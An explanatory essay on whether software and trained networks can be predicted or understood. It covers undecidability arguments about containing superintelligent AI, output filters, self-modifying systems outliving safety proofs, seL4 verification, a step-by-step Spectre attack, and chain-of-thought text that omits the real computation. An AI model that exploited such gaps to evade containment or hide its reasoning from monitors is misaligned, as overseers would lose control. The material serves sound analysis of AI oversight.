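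Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow said he expected the answer to be no but did not expect to see a proof. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson said this had long been considered a "warmup" for P ≠ NP.

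A related belief had collapsed in October. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c some constant above zero. OpenAI refuted it with a method whose running time Fortnow gave in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a formula with n variables and m conditions, it takes

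(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)) steps

where O hides constant factors. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis independently. An internal Claude model had found the core of that method on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens of output with no human input. Both methods also count the solutions, which is a harder task than finding out whether there are any.

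The exponent in OpenAI's formula grows only slightly more slowly than n. The best earlier methods for 3-SAT took about 1.31^n, or 2^(0.39n), steps. Even ignoring the hidden constant, the new exponent falls below 0.39n only for formulas with more than 2^500 variables, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. The actual threshold is much higher. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the method tries every setting unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions.

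It would be a poor way to check software even without this threshold, because translating a program into a formula adds so many variables. A program with 100 input bits and 10,000 elementary operations becomes a formula with about 10,100 variables. To be faster than trying all 2^100 inputs, a method would have to reduce the exponent from 10,100 to below 100. Fortnow makes a similar point about the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities. Translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the refutation yields nothing new for that problem.

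Engineers instead use programs called SAT solvers. Most of these guess a value for one variable, work out what follows, and when they reach a contradiction, add a condition that rules out the combination of values that caused it. SAT solvers often succeed on formulas with very many variables, but fail on some much smaller ones. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicted that no version of the October method would ever outperform them.

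The refutation did more damage to theory. Researchers had used the hypothesis, and a stronger version that was refuted with it, to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. Those arguments now rest on a false premise, although their conclusions may still be true. Anyone who used the hypothesis to explain why checking programs must be slow now needs another reason. P ≠ NP would be a weaker one, and whether it is true may not matter much in practice. *Computational Complexity* points out that P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, and that solvers could handle every problem people care about even if P ≠ NP.

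### Code that hides what it does

A programmer can also deliberately hide what a program does from people who read its code. Suppose a program stores a scrambled version of a password, produced by a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. It scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored value. Someone who reads the code learns the function and the stored value, but not the password. The programmer can also encrypt a second program inside the first, using the password as the key. A reader can then see that the code has a hidden part, but cannot find out what triggers it or what it does. This assumes that the function really is hard to reverse and that the password is too long to guess.

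Obfuscation is the deliberate disguising of code. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Boaz Barak and colleagues (2001) proved that no tool can disguise every program so well that its code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. Their counterexample is, roughly, a program that outputs a secret when its input is the code of a program that behaves the same way. Anyone who has the program's code, however well disguised, can get the secret by using that code as the input, but someone who can only run the program doesn't have the code to do this.

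A weaker kind of disguise, called indistinguishability obfuscation, seems possible for all programs. If two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient method can tell which of them a disguised version came from. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai (2021), showed how to achieve this if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts then believed. The hardness assumptions would fail if P equalled NP, and the known constructions were far too slow for everyday software.

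Someone with the full text of such a program may therefore lack what Creel calls structural transparency, and more study won't provide it. But most programmers want colleagues to understand their code, and a buyer can refuse software that nobody can read. Once the hidden part has run, a trace also records what its instructions did, though they may already have caused damage.

### From undecidability to unpredictable AI

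Several writers have used these theorems to argue that nobody can predict or contain advanced AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives one of the clearest versions. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm people. Now take a program that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then does something harmful. This program does harm exactly if T stops on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. The argument is the same as the one about 12,000, with harm in place of the number.

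The theorem covers arbitrary programs, so applying it to a particular AI takes a further assumption. The assumption made is that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, must be able to run any program on any input because the world it deals with is arbitrarily complex. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* likewise argues from Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will be irreducible and unpredictable. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* concludes, partly from incomputability, that full prediction is impossible.

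Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Unpredictability of AI*, without relying on the halting problem, that people cannot predict every decision of a system more intelligent than themselves. If they could, they could make the same decisions, and the system would not be more intelligent. But people can predict a system's decisions by running a copy of it, even if they couldn't work out those decisions themselves, as with a strong chess program.

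The usual reply to Alfonseca and colleagues is that engineers only need to check one program at a time. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable, even if it is written in a language that can express any computation. CSER adds that designers can build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

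Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can check every possible AI, and recommend building AI systems from parts already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. They also want every system to be guaranteed to stop. Ordinary neural networks already meet that condition on each forward pass, because they carry out a fixed number of operations. If the input has L bits, one could in principle check all 2^L inputs, so whether the network's outputs are acceptable is decidable, but the check would take far too much computation. Melo and colleagues suggest an alternative that needs less computation, a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. The filter needs a program that recognises unacceptable outputs, and they admit that writing one is the main difficulty.

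The reply is logically correct. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it otherwise, and they prove that no control can do both correctly for every program. A control that blocks every program it cannot prove safe will never let a harmful one through, provided that its proofs are sound. It will also block some harmless programs, much as the Java compiler does. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted classes of programs, which they think are too limited for the problems people would want a superintelligence to solve. They may be right, but that is a judgement about usefulness, which the halting problem doesn't establish.

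However, their assumption is more plausible than CSER suggests. Each forward pass of a language model is certain to finish, but a model that can write and run programs brings arbitrary code into the system. A time limit ensures that those programs stop too, but they could still do harm before then.

Gumbau Mezquita raises a related objection to Melo and colleagues. He grants that a single finite system can in principle be checked, though this would take enormous computing resources. But he proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself, and concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. On a computer with fixed memory, self-modification doesn't prevent a complete check in principle, because the program is part of the state and a check of all reachable states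 includes every rewritten version. The objection does apply to systems that can acquire more memory or move to other machines. Even these could keep a guarantee by accepting only changes that come with a proof of safety, though Gumbau Mezquita would regard that as giving up some of their generality.

CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and may have unintended consequences. Its reply also works best for programs designed to be checked, whereas the developers of a large, old program such as Firefox must work with the existing code.

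## Whether anyone can understand a large program

If a competent programmer can read the 700 lines of llama2.c in an afternoon, a million lines would take about 1,400 afternoons, or nearly four years without a day off. Firefox is several times that size and changes daily, so no one can have read all of its current code. But size alone does not explain why software surprises people, because airliners seldom surprise the engineers who design them, even though no one knows every part of one. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the software engineer David Parnas attributed this difference to the kinds of mathematics that describe software and airliners.

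### Many states, little repetition and no continuity

Parnas had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years when he joined a panel on computing for the planned American defence against nuclear missiles, known as Star Wars. He resigned in June 1985 because he thought nobody could build trustworthy software for it. Part of his case was specific to that system, which nobody could test under realistic conditions before a nuclear war. But he started from an argument about software in general.

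He wrote that engineers have two ways of making sure a product behaves as expected. For a bridge or an amplifier, they use the mathematics of continuous functions, where a small change in input makes a small change in output. An engineer who has tested a bridge with loads of 10 and 12 tonnes can be fairly confident about how it will behave under 11. For machines that jump between separate states, engineers used to test every state, which worked because there were few of them.

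Computer hardware has far too many states to test one by one, but it consists largely of copies of a few small circuits. *Predicting Computer Behavior* (Good, 1988) gives the example of a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. Testing every pair of numbers would take over 58,000 years at ten million additions a second. But engineers can build the circuit as a chain of 32 identical cells, each of which adds two bits and a carry from the cell before. Each cell has only eight possible inputs, so 256 tests cover all 32 cells. If every cell works, the chain adds correctly, because it carries digits the way children learn to in school.

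Software is seldom repetitive, because programmers rarely have a good reason to build a program out of many copies of the same part, and a program has vastly more states than the non-repetitive parts of the hardware. It is also not continuous. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Test drives with 25 and 27 leaves would not reveal the problem. Parnas thought this difference from other engineering was fundamental and that better technology would not remove it.

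Parnas's point is compatible with Turing's view that discrete-state machines are easier to predict than the physical world. The gates in such machines remove physical errors, such as a slightly wrong voltage. Parnas had in mind a change to an input or an instruction, which gates don't remove because it alters at least one whole bit.

Parnas also chose convenient examples from the physical world. A snow slope obeys continuous laws too, and Turing's avalanche example shows how large the effects of a tiny change can be on one. Engineers keep bridges well away from such behaviour by making them stronger than necessary. As Good observed, these safety margins depend on continuity, so software engineers can't use them to protect a program against a single wrong bit.

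Parnas argued that so much software works well enough to use because programming is "a trial and error craft". Programmers spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it, and companies release it once the rate of new errors has fallen to a level that managers accept. Users then learn what to avoid. If this is right, most people's confidence in a program like Firefox comes mainly from statistics about its past runs, and very little from anyone's understanding of the code.

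### Fifty decisions

A program that makes 50 independent yes-or-no decisions in sequence has 2^50 possible paths, or about 10^15. A machine that tried a million paths a second would need about 36 years to try them all, and ten more decisions would raise that to about 37,000 years. Fifty decisions fit into a few pages of code. In real programs, many decisions depend on earlier ones, which rules out some paths, but loops add more.

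Trying each path once would still not be enough, because many inputs usually follow the same path. For example, a path that divides a by b may work for every value of b except 0.

The possibilities multiply when a computer does several things at once. Two activities of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion orders. Parnas mentions a space shuttle that failed to launch on time because events happened in a combination that extensive testing had not caught.

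The standard remedy is to divide the program into modules, parts that affect each other only in ways the programmers have written down. If ten modules contain five of the decisions each, every module has 32 paths, for a total of 320. A machine that tries a million paths a second can test them all in about a third of a millisecond. This works only if the modules are separate. If one module is supposed to pass the next a positive number, engineers can test the second module on positive numbers alone, but they must also make sure that the first never produces anything else.

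Parnas had spent years promoting modules, and in 1977 the US Navy asked him to demonstrate their value by rebuilding one of its programs. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. It showed that most of the methods could be applied to military software, but that applying them was hard. The main difficulty was deciding where to divide the program, which engineers could do well only if they had built something similar before. For instance, his team had unexpected trouble separating the mathematical model of the earth's shape from the code that relied on it. He wrote that even in well-divided programs, people can't fully grasp all the conditions that arise when the modules interact.

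### Proving a three-line program correct

Good noted that a few tests can settle a question if somebody has already done some mathematics. Two measurements are enough to fix a straight line everywhere, provided one knows that it is straight. For programs, mathematics can replace the tests altogether. The following program, in Python, divides a by b by repeated subtraction:

```
q, r = 0, a
while r >= b:
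    q, r = q + 1, r - b
```

Here q counts the subtractions and r holds what is left. With a = 17 and b = 5, the pair (q, r) goes from (0, 17) to (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2). The program then stops, because 2 is less than 5.

The specification is that for whole numbers a ≥ 0 and b > 0, the program stops with a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b. The proof has four steps.

1. After the first line, q is 0 and r is a. So a = q·b + r, and r is at least 0.
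2. Suppose both of these facts hold when a round of the loop begins. The third line runs only if r is at least b, so r − b is at least 0. And (q + 1)·b + (r − b) equals q·b + r, which is a. So both facts still hold when the round ends.
3. Each round lowers r by at least 1, and r never falls below 0. The loop therefore ends after at most a rounds.
4. It ends only when r is less than b. Together with the two facts from step 2, this is the specification.

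The proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers without anyone having to run the program. It also shows why the condition on b is needed. If b is 0, r never gets smaller and the program never stops.

The inventive part is finding the facts that every round preserves, which computer scientists call an invariant. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can do this for every program, but it doesn't prevent a person from doing it for this one. The method is nearly as old as the electronic computer. According to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), Turing and John von Neumann had each used it on a small program well before Robert Floyd described it in general form in 1967.

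### A kernel with a proof

The programs whose proofs Parnas had seen by 1985 were all well under 500 lines and did easily defined mathematical tasks. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), a group in Sydney, reported in *seL4* that they had written a much more useful program, a microkernel, and verified it with a proof. A microkernel is a small operating-system kernel that leaves jobs such as running the printer to ordinary programs. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine.

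The group described the kernel three times. The first description is an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do. The second is more detailed and contains the data structures and algorithms. The group translated it automatically from a prototype in the language Haskell. The third is the C code that runs. The proof connects them by showing that if the C code and the specification are in matching states, then after anything the C code does next, the specification has a permitted step that makes the states match again. So, as in step 2 of the division proof, they match for as long as the kernel runs.

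| Part | Size | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines | about 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | about 2 person-months |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | about 4 person-months |
| Proof, with its libraries | 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years |

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, estimates that the proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. It covers 7,500 lines of C, with about 27 lines of proof for each. Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could use. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take only six person-years.

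Modules helped less than one might hope. For example, the kernel keeps some information in linked lists, in which each item records where the next and previous ones are. Proving that a list stays intact requires checking the whole kernel, not just the functions that use the list, because any other part could overwrite it by accident. The group proved more than 150 such invariants, which took up 80 per cent of the effort in the first stage. The designers made their task easier by confining the kernel to one processor and keeping interruptions switched off most of the time, which avoids most of the interleavings that multiply paths.

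By the time work on the C code's proof began in earnest, students using the kernel and engineers adapting it to a different processor had found 16 defects. The verification found another 144. An earlier stage of the verification had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, around half of them because of bugs.

Klein and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never enters an endless loop and never follows a null pointer. They wrote that "we can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". Prediction here means a guarantee for all inputs. The proof assumes that programs running on the kernel can do anything to their own memory, so it holds for malicious programs as well as well-behaved ones. For the same reason, it doesn't help predict what any of those programs will do.

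The guarantee also has conditions. The list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes:

- about 340 lines of assembly code, in the version for ARM processors, which engineers have reviewed by hand
- about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up
- the hardware, including the caches that hold copies of recently used memory
- devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, such as some network cards, which could overwrite the kernel.

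In 2009 the list also included the compiler, the program that translates C into the processor's instructions. The developers have since removed it from the list for some processors by using automatic tools to prove that the translated kernel matches the C code.

Engineers still test seL4. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they test the parts the proof assumes are correct, configurations it doesn't cover, and the kernel's speed. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended, since a proof can't show that the specification describes what people want.

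### What the hardware model left out

Assumptions about hardware can fail even when every chip works as its manual describes. In January 2018, researchers including Paul Kocher and Jann Horn disclosed a set of flaws called Spectre, which affected processors from Intel, AMD and ARM. The flaws came from a technique for saving time. When a processor reaches a conditional jump before it has the number that decides the jump, it guesses the outcome and carries on. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, leaving the registers and memory as the rule F requires, but the data it fetched in the meantime can remain in the cache.

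Suppose a program holds a list of 16 entries and looks up entry x only if x is below 16. It then uses the entry to choose which of 256 places in a second table to read.

1. An attacker makes many requests with x below 16, so the processor comes to guess that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker then asks for entry 5,000. The list has no such entry, but that position in memory contains a secret, say the number 83.
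3. Before the check is finished, the processor reads the 83 and fetches place 83 of the second table, which puts a copy in the cache.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its results.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. Place 83 comes back fastest, so the secret is 83.

Anyone reading this program would have found that it checks x correctly, and a proof that it never returns an entry outside the list would have been sound. Programmers' usual model of a processor describes what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long it takes. Good warned in 1988 that a description of a computer can rule out harm only if it includes the timing of every step. Few software engineers have such a description, and a modern processor's manual doesn't provide one.

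seL4's developers are open about this gap. Their proof that the kernel follows its specification does not depend on timing. They also have a proof that secrets do not leak from one program to another, but it covers only leaks through what the kernel stores, and leaves out those that an attacker can detect with a clock.

### Whether anyone should believe such proofs

Long before seL4, some computer scientists argued that proofs about programs were a mistake. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains the proof to a colleague, referees read it, and others restate it in their own terms and use it. After years of this, people trust the theorem, though mathematicians hardly ever derive it step by step from axioms. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem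 stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw.

De Millo and colleagues thought that nothing like this could happen to a proof about a program, because such proofs are so long and dull that nobody will read them, discuss them or build on them. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier, gets back 20,000 lines and the word "VERIFIED", and can only take the result on faith.

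They also objected that people's requirements are informal, so no proof can show that a specification captures them, and that for real systems the specification may be as long as the program. The French railways' payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 rates of pay. Their other objection was that real programs change all the time. Altering one line can break a program, so they saw no reason why a proof should survive the change. Nor did they see why a proof about a large system should be the sum of proofs about its parts.

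Readers of the journal disagreed about the paper. Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, were delighted with it. In the same set of letters, Leslie Lamport compared testing to the way people did geometry before Euclid, by drawing a few diagrams and seeing whether the theorem seemed to hold. On this view, an unverified program is only a conjecture. W. D. Maurer replied that a program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and that changing one subroutine leaves most of the other proofs unaffected. He pointed out that nobody reads the machine instructions a compiler produces either, yet people trust compilers. Maurer agreed that no proof can show what users want. He offered to verify a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000, but admitted that this was not worth the money.

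De Millo and colleagues wrote in their response that there was no objective evidence that proving programs correct worked as well as ordinary testing. seL4 provided some, though the comparison of 144 defects with 16 was not controlled. It is also a counterexample to their claim that nobody could ever verify a system big and flexible enough for a real task. They were right that people would not read the proof. But Isabelle, the program that checks it, can write out the reasoning in a form that a small, separate program can check again, so a sceptic has to trust only a modest amount of code. Their argument about the effort required is the stronger one so far. At seL4's rate, a proof for a million lines of C would take more than 2,000 person-years, and Firefox has no specification to prove it against.

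The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) raised a different objection in *Program verification: the very idea*. C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, had claimed that one could in principle deduce everything about running a program from its text. Fetzer replied that this is possible for an algorithm, which is an abstract structure, but not for a program, which makes a physical machine do things. He argued that knowledge of physical things comes from observation and is never certain, so complete reliability is "not even a theoretical possibility".

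Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that verification can't be impossible, because one line of logic proves that any program meets a specification that demands nothing. This refutes the literal claim but not the worry behind it, which Barwise addresses in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. A proof is about a mathematical model of the computer, and its conclusion applies to the real machine as far as the model fits. The same is true of mathematics applied to a bridge or a planet. Barwise thought computers were, if anything, an easier case than most, because people build them and know fairly well how they work. But he also thought verifiers often wrote as if the model and the machine were the same thing.

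Spectre supports both Fetzer and Barwise. As Fetzer had warned, a valid proof about the model did not guarantee how the machine would behave. But engineers could find, describe and partly repair the specific mismatch between the model and the machine, and proofs that did not concern timing were unaffected. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against people who think that proof makes testing unnecessary.

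### When AI reads and writes the code

Proofs now take much less work to write. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes an experiment by Josef Urban in which a language model worked through a topology textbook and wrote about 130,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics in around two weeks. The seL4 proof is about one and a half times as long and took 20 person-years. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the textbook already contained the arguments, whereas seL4's engineers had to find their invariants themselves. Researchers are now using language models for that kind of work too, to write proofs for operating systems and other basic software.

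At that speed, proofs soon become too long for people to read. Urban's 130,000 lines are more than six times the length of the unreadable proof that De Millo and colleagues imagined. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take four and a half days, so people leave the checking to the computer.

AI has made existing code easier to understand. A language model can explain what an unfamiliar program does and point out likely mistakes, though it will miss some and report others that aren't there. How much an observer, including an attacker, can predict from code now depends partly on whether they have an AI to help read it.

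Sometimes the source code isn't available. Game publishers normally sell only the processor instructions, without the source code or the names and comments in it. Teams of volunteers have spent years reconstructing the source code of some games. The task suits AI because a computer can check the result against the original game. However, the reconstructed code can match the original even if nobody understands how the game works.

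AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and it writes faster than people can read, so more and more software goes into use that no person has read. Even when nobody fully understood a traditional program, its authors had once understood their own parts, and a colleague could ask them why a line was there. The user of an AI-written program can ask a model for an explanation, but the explanation may be wrong.

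A computer-checked proof is more dependable than an explanation, and AI can now write the program, the specification and the proof together. A person then most needs to read the specification, because the checker will accept a proof of the wrong property. For example, if the specification of the division program required only that a = q·b + r, the first line alone, which sets q to 0 and r to a, could be proved correct without doing any division.

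## The case that trained networks are different

Turing wrote in 1950 that the aim in ordinary computing is to have "a clear mental picture" of the machine's state at each moment, though this is achieved only with a struggle. He expected that a learning machine's teacher, by contrast, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

Turing wanted such machines because they would save work. He wrote about 1,000 binary digits of program a day, and estimated that 60 people might need 50 years to write a program that could pass for a person in written conversation. It seemed quicker to write a simple "child" program and teach it. At Turing's pace, one person would need about three million years to write out a model's 70 billion weights.

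Turing also wanted his definition of a machine to allow for machines that work even though their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used largely experimental methods. Trained networks fit this description well. If Turing was right about the teacher, someone with a network's code, weights and traces may know far less about the network than someone with comparable records knows about an ordinary program.

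### One learning rule, two results

Training a language model changes only its weights. The processor's rule F and the few hundred lines of the program stay the same. Creel therefore distinguishes the algorithm that guides the learning in a machine-learning system from the one that the system learns, and someone can know the first without knowing the second.

A perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, is small enough to show both. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is more than 1. Both weights start at 0. The learning algorithm goes through the four possible pairs of inputs again and again:

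1. If the output is 0 and should be 1, add 0.3 to the weight of every input that is 1.
2. If the output is 1 and should be 0, subtract 0.3 from those weights.
3. Stop after a round without mistakes.

If the examples require a 1 only when both inputs are 1, the weights end up at 0.6 and 0.6. A single 0.6 is below the threshold and two together are above it, which gives "and". If the examples require a 1 when at least one input is 1, the weights end up at 1.2 and 1.2. One 1.2 is enough to pass the threshold, which gives "or". The learning algorithm is the same in both cases, so reading it doesn't reveal which function was learned, but reading the weights does.

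Samuel's checkers program was readable in a similar way, because each of its weights applied to a factor that a person had chosen and named. A large weight on pieces gained meant gaining pieces counted heavily in the program's evaluation of a position. In a modern network, training also determines what the factors are, and nobody names them.

Creel gives an example of why this matters to scientists. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, detects about 600 million collisions a second, and its software discards all but about 100 of them. Physicists have considered sorting the collisions with deep neural networks, which are faster than the older methods, but nobody could reconstruct why a network kept one collision and discarded another. Some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare" because they want to check the procedure that decides which data they see.

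### What makes a process opaque

Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* quotes the most widely used definition of this kind of ignorance, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge of it. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Both definitions depend on the observer, as predictability does. Greif notes that Humphreys also considered science that AI systems could follow and people could not.

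Humphreys had earlier argued that computations are opaque partly because computers are too fast for people to follow. He suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. Creel disagrees. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but people can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Slowing a long computation down would not help much either, because examining every step could take longer than a human life. Someone who did finish might still not know how the steps combined to produce the result, or how much each had contributed.

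Creel also quotes Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology. Burrell (2016) attributed the difficulty to a mismatch between optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". A doctor explains a diagnosis by a few findings, such as a fever and a recent journey. The diagnostic networks that Creel describes weigh hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. Training changes the weights in whatever way reduces errors, so these factors need not fall into groups that a doctor would recognise.

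### A complete trace that explains little

Llama 70B, the model with the 140-gigabyte file, has 80 layers. For every token, each layer outputs 8,192 numbers, which the next layer takes as its input, for a total of 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers. To calculate them, the computer uses each of the 70 billion weights once, in a multiplication and an addition, which takes about 140 billion operations. Comparing the token with earlier ones takes additional operations, especially in long texts. A person doing one operation a second would need more than 4,400 years for a single token.

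Printing the layer outputs alone, at 500 numbers to a page, would take about 1,300 pages per token. An answer of 700 tokens, roughly 500 words, would fill more than 900,000 pages. Nobody needs to store these numbers, because anyone with the weights and the list of tokens can recalculate them exactly or almost exactly. A complete execution trace of a network is therefore easy to obtain.

The number of operations in a forward pass hardly depends on what the text is about, so an engineer can predict how long the pass will take without looking at the weights. This isn't possible for many ordinary programs, because how long their loops run depends on the data.

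The trace is much less helpful for finding out why the model chose a particular word. The Firefox developer's wrong width was in a place that a programmer had set aside for widths, and a single instruction had put it there. Suppose instead that the 4,117th output of layer 37 is 0.83. No programmer decided what that number should represent, and it has no single cause. In general, all 8,192 outputs of layer 36 contributed to it, some of them very slightly. Each of those depends on all 8,192 outputs of layer 35, so there are already some 67 million routes back through two layers, and tracing the number further soon involves the whole network.

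In Creel's terms, an observer with this trace has run transparency but lacks functional transparency. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues similarly in *On AI "Black Boxes"* that people can measure everything inside a network with perfect precision and still be unable to explain it rationally. He relies on Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility and suspects that no full explanation will ever exist, but he expects engineers to make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable". Irreducibility and predictability are compatible, as Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata show, though the irreducibility of networks is only a conjecture.

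### Studying a microprocessor as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much one can learn from complete records of a machine without knowing its design. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied neuroscientists' methods for studying brains to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and Atari's first popular games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how all of its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, were connected.

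Jonas and Kording used this wiring diagram to simulate the chip as it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. This record is far more complete than any that neuroscientists can make of a brain. The chip is also deterministic, and the experimenters could damage any part of it.

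| What Jonas and Kording did | What they found | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type, used in different circuits |
| Jammed one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one of the games needed | The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers |
| Compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors whose activity followed brightness closely | The ones they examined have no direct role in setting it |
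| Averaged the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those of brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Tested whether one region's past activity helped predict another's | Some real influences between regions | The test missed others, such as one from the accumulator, which holds results, to the registers in Pitfall |
| Reduced all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

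The clearest warning is in the second row. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and jamming any one of 200 others stopped two. A researcher who looked at the 186 that mattered to only one game might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". The result would be repeatable and based on an experiment rather than a correlation, but it would be wrong about what the transistor does and would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

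None of the methods led to the description that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers to a unit that does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording thought that experiments isolating one operation would have helped, for example by making the chip repeat the same sum, and that anyone who knew processors contain adders could have searched for them. They did not conclude that the description was out of reach, but more data of the same kind would not have replaced these ideas.

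### How far the lesson carries over

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the lesson to AI. It argues that researchers who look for explanations inside networks repeat the mistake, because they collect correlations from systems whose design nobody has specified.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that the chip is a misleading comparison for trained networks. Engineers build computers in levels that can be designed separately. The people who designed the 6502 didn't need to know about Donkey Kong, and the game's programmers didn't need to know about individual transistors, so it would be odd if a transistor's activity had much to do with the game. Training adjusts the whole network little by little towards better results, without separating it into levels like these, and this seems to tie its internal values more closely to the things it deals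 with. The essay offers this as a guess, but supports it by noting that researchers have already found far more recognisable patterns in language models than Jonas and Kording found in the chip.

The difference in levels seems right. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in the program on the cartridge, and the processor carries out the same small set of instructions for both, so the processor was the wrong place to look for the game. The corresponding mistake with a language model would be to study the transistors of the graphics chip that runs it. Researchers instead study the weights and the layer outputs, where the difference between one model and another must be.

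Better access is a weaker reason for optimism. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying artificial networks over brains. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, read all the connections and their strengths, switch any unit off, and share identical copies of the network with colleagues. But Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring, a noiseless record and the power to disable any part of their chip, and still fell short of explaining how it worked. They could also check their results against the chip's design, which is how they knew that there was no Donkey Kong transistor. A trained network has no such design to consult, so researchers need another way to catch a similar mistake.

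### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a chain of thought, looks like the sort of record an observer needs, because it is in plain language and far shorter than 1,300 pages per token.

A model's written reasoning is not an execution trace, however. The program samples each word of it the same way it samples any other word. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, a token can convey at most about 17 bits, whereas the 655,360 layer outputs behind one token of Llama 70B come to about 10 million bits. The text therefore omits almost all of the computation, and nothing about how it is produced guarantees that it includes the parts that mattered.

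The written reasoning still affects the answer, because each new token joins the input for all later passes. It resembles the working a pupil writes down while multiplying 17 by 24. A teacher who sees 340 and 68 can be fairly sure that the pupil added them, but cannot tell how the pupil got either number, or whether the pupil copied a neighbour's answer and wrote the working afterwards.

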